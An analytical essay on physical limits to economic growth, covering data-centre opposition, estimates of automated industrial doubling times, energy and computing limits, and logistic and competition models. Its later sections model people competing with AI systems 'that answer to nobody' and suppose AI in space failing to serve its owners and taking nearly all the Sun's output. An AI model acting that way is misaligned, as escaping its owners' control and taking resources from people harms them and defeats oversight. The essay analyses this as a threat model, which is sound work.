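Data centres take up little of any country's land, but each one needs a particular site, and the neighbours may object. Relae, which tracks data centre projects, counted 16 in the United States that were stopped by opposition in the third quarter of 2026, representing about $64 billion in planned investment, up from seven projects a year earlier (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026). Local governments rejected seven and used zoning bans to stop four, and developers withdrew the other five. AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) reports that voters in dozens of cities approved restrictions or bans in the November elections.

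Counts that include delayed projects are higher. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) gives those totals for the first quarter and counts 833 opposition groups in 49 states. *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (TechSpot, 2026) reports 45 projects worth $68 billion for the second quarter. Many delayed projects may still go ahead, so these figures don't show that opposition weakened before the third quarter.

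The $64 billion is about 30% of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested in the same quarter. That comparison overstates the effect of opposition, because developers spread a project's cost over several years and can try again in the next county. Opposition is now strong enough to influence where companies build, but it would limit how much they build worldwide only if it succeeded in most of the places with enough electricity.

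### How fast machines could build more machines

Suppose a machine can build either another machine or a power plant in six months, and every machine needs one power plant. Each machine then takes a year to build a new machine and the plant to run it, so the stock of machines can double in a year. If a power plant takes a year to build instead, the pair takes 18 months and the stock grows by about 59% a year. Parts that are slow to build lower the growth rate, but the economy can partly compensate by assigning more machines to build them.

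In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates how quickly an economy could double its physical output, using data on 402 industries from the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all the work but that technology otherwise stays the same. An economy that reinvested as much as possible would then double its output about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. Doubling would take 20 months if the economy reinvested half of its output, and nearly two years if it stopped burning fossil fuels.

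The first doublings would be slower, since few suitable robots exist. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. In the Forethought essay, Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI was also about a year per doubling. Davidson finds it plausible that physical infrastructure could eventually double in weeks, but that would need technology far beyond what Binder assumes.

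Critics have mostly looked for an input that can't keep up:

- **Chips.** One reader of *The AI industrial explosion*, a technical version of Binder's argument, noted that many people expect chip production to be the bottleneck. Binder replied that chipmaking is a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could expand it to make up for long lead times. This is a claim about an economy already organised for growth, and today's chip factories could still delay the start.
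- **Minerals.** A reader of an earlier version, *AI industrial takeoff*, estimated that getting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. Binder answers the general worry by pointing out that mining is only about 1% of output. That is reassuring if mining costs rise tenfold, but not if they rise a hundredfold. Manufacturers would then have to find substitutes.
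- **Human tasks.** If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder calculates that production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because people could move from the other 19. That is just over four doublings. Binder expects engineers to automate the last tasks by then, which is the point on which economists who believe in weak links disagree.
- **Regulation.** Binder thinks rules would slow the process but not stop it, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and some country would want the profits.

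An earlier review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), considered nine objections and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. It still concluded that high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted, partly because nobody knew how strictly governments would regulate AI or how severe physical bottlenecks would be. Binder's calculation somewhat weakens the concern about physical bottlenecks, but it offers little evidence about regulation or about when AI will be able to do all physical work.

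### How far away the limits are

Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, which is 1,361 watts per square metre multiplied by the area of Earth's disc. People use about 620 exajoules of energy a year, or just under 20 terawatts. That rate would have to grow about 9,000-fold, or double about 13 times, to equal the sunlight Earth intercepts.

Nobody could use all of that. About half of the sunlight reaches the ground, and land covers 29% of the planet. If solar panels covered a tenth of the land and turned 20% of the light into electricity, they would supply about 500 terawatts, or 26 times present energy use. The table also includes the Sun's entire output, more than two billion times what reaches Earth:

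| Limit | Multiple of present use | Doublings | At one doubling a year | At 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels on a tenth of the land | 26 | 4.7 | 5 years | 165 years |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 9,000 | 13 | 13 years | 460 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 20 trillion | 44 | 44 years | 1,500 years |

How soon an economy reaches a physical limit depends more on its growth rate than on the size of the limit. An economy that doubled every year would be using all the sunlight that reaches Earth long before one growing at 2% a year had covered a tenth of the land with solar panels.

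Heat could be a problem sooner. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, so nuclear plants supplying 60 times present energy use would warm the planet about as much as the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. Solar panels would add less heat, since much of the light they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway.

Output can also grow without more energy if machines become more efficient, but physics limits how efficient computing can be. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a simple 16-bit calculation. If each calculation had to erase 1,000 bits, a figure chosen only for illustration, chips could become about 250,000 times as efficient as the H100, or 18 doublings. Ordinary silicon chips would probably stop improving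 well before that. In theory, computers that avoid erasing information could go further.

### S-shaped growth

The simplest equation for growth towards a limit is

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/M)

where M is the maximum and r is the growth rate when x is small. Ord gives an equivalent version as an example of how exponential growth comes to an end. When x is 1% of the maximum, growth is 99% of its unrestricted rate. At half the maximum it is 50%, and at 90% it is only 10%. Plotted over time, this makes an S-shaped curve.

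Growth along the curve slows little until the limit is close. At 10% of the maximum, the percentage growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, although the limit is little more than three doublings away. If x doubles every year at first, it takes 6.6 years to go from 1% of the maximum to half, and another 6.6 to reach 99%. We therefore can't tell from the rapid growth in AI compute up to 2026 whether the limit is near or far.

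### Two parties under one limit

With two parties, each one's growth can use up the other's room. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed equations for this kind of competition in the 1920s to describe animal populations. Let x be the resources that people control and y the resources controlled by AI systems that answer to nobody:

dx/dt = r_x·x·(1 − (x + a·y)/M)

dy/dt = r_y·y·(1 − (y + b·x)/M)

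The number a compares how much an extra unit of AI resources holds people back with how much an extra unit of their own resources does. If a is 0.5, the extra unit of AI resources holds them back half as much. The number b is the same comparison for the effect of people's resources on AI systems.

If both parties survive, growth stops when x + a·y = M and y + b·x = M. The early growth rates, r_x and r_y, do not appear in these conditions. With M at 100, the possible outcomes are:

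| a | b | People end with | AI systems end with | Does the start matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 67 | 67 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 24 | 95 | No |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 100 | No |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 or 100 | 100 or 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | Any split of 100 | The rest | Yes |

The two parties can coexist indefinitely only if a and b are both below 1, so that each limits itself more than it limits the other. (If their maximums differ, a must be below M_x/M_y and b below M_y/M_x.) Their combined total can then exceed 100 because they use partly different resources. In the first row, AI systems would end up level with people even if they grew ten times as fast at the start.

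Coexistence doesn't rule out dominance. In the second row people survive indefinitely, but with only 20% of the resources.

Early growth rates matter when the result depends on the starting point. Suppose that, in the fourth row's case, people begin with 9 units and AI systems with 1. If both grow equally fast, people eventually take everything. If AI systems initially grow three times as fast, they overtake people before the room for growth runs out, and people end with nothing.

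In the last row, both parties need exactly the same resources and neither can push the other out, so the shares freeze when the total reaches the limit. How far they shift before then depends on how far away the limit is. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of all resources and their early growth rate is twice as high:

| Limit, as a multiple of the starting total | AI systems' final share |
|---|---|
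| 10 | 9% |
| 26 | 18% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 9,000 | 90% |

If the limit were solar panels on a tenth of the land, AI systems' share would stop growing at 18%. If it were all the sunlight reaching Earth, their share would reach 90%. A limit that growth reaches early can therefore prevent dominance, but only if neither party can take what the other already has.

### From growth to rivalry

Nobody has measured a and b for people and AI systems. Today, AI companies compete for chips with each other much more than with households, which suggests low values. But AI systems that did every kind of work might compete for most of the land, metal and energy that people want. The equations also assume that a party gives way automatically when it is crowded, but people can keep a field that somebody else could use better until they sell it or lose it through legal action or force.

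A law can therefore change the outcome in a way that a physical limit can't. People lose everything in the third row of the table of outcomes, but they would keep at least 20 of the 100 units if a law reserved those 20 for them and AI systems could not use or take them. The reserve would have to include energy and water as well as land, since people could not live on a field they couldn't irrigate. Someone would also have to be able to enforce the law after AI systems had taken the other 80 units.

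Without such protection, a falling share becomes more dangerous when growth stops. If the total grows by 3% a year and people's share shrinks by 2% a year, their resources still grow by about 1% a year. If the total stops growing and their share keeps shrinking at the same rate, their resources halve in 34 years. Each side also has more reason to fight. A party that can double its resources in a year by investing may not find it worthwhile to use many of them to attack a rival, but once growth stops, it can get more only by taking from others.

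### Claiming new resources before growth ends

The limit may rise if someone reaches resources that nobody yet controls. In the Forethought essay, Davidson argues that claiming such resources could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country produces 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Eventually it runs out of things to invent, other countries copy its technology, and its share falls to perhaps 25%. But if it claims 90% of the solar system's energy while it is ahead, the other countries would have only the remaining 10%, even after copying its technology.

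Davidson also considers whether claiming resources could create a lead in the first place. A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the resources in space, because its rivals would send machines too. They would have a strong reason to do so, since a country that took everything could later dominate them. If everyone claims in proportion to output, shares stay the same. The leader would gain only if it had a first-mover advantage or could persuade the others that it would respect their sovereignty. Davidson leaves open whether it could.

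A head start may be enough to give one country most of the available territory. Suppose two equally rich countries send out machines that double the territory they occupy every year, and one country starts two years earlier. Once both have started, the first country always has four times as much territory as the second, so it holds 80% when no unclaimed territory is left. If the machines doubled their territory every month, a two-month lead would have the same effect. Claiming territory in proportion to output therefore keeps shares stable only if everyone can start at about the same time.

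Countries could agree on a division before anyone knows who will be ahead. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids them from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies as territory. But it doesn't clearly settle who owns extracted materials, and a 2015 American law lets companies keep what they mine. Such an agreement would also need a way to stop a country from ignoring it after becoming much stronger than the others.

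AI systems would probably do most of the work in space, since they don't need air or food. They would also have to make many decisions alone, because a signal takes more than four hours to reach Neptune. If the systems served their owners reliably, the new resources would belong to the people who sent them out. If they did not, people might have financed the expansion of a rival. If the AI systems then took all of the Sun's output except the sunlight that reaches Earth, people would have up to 9,000 times as much energy as they use now, but less than a billionth of the total.
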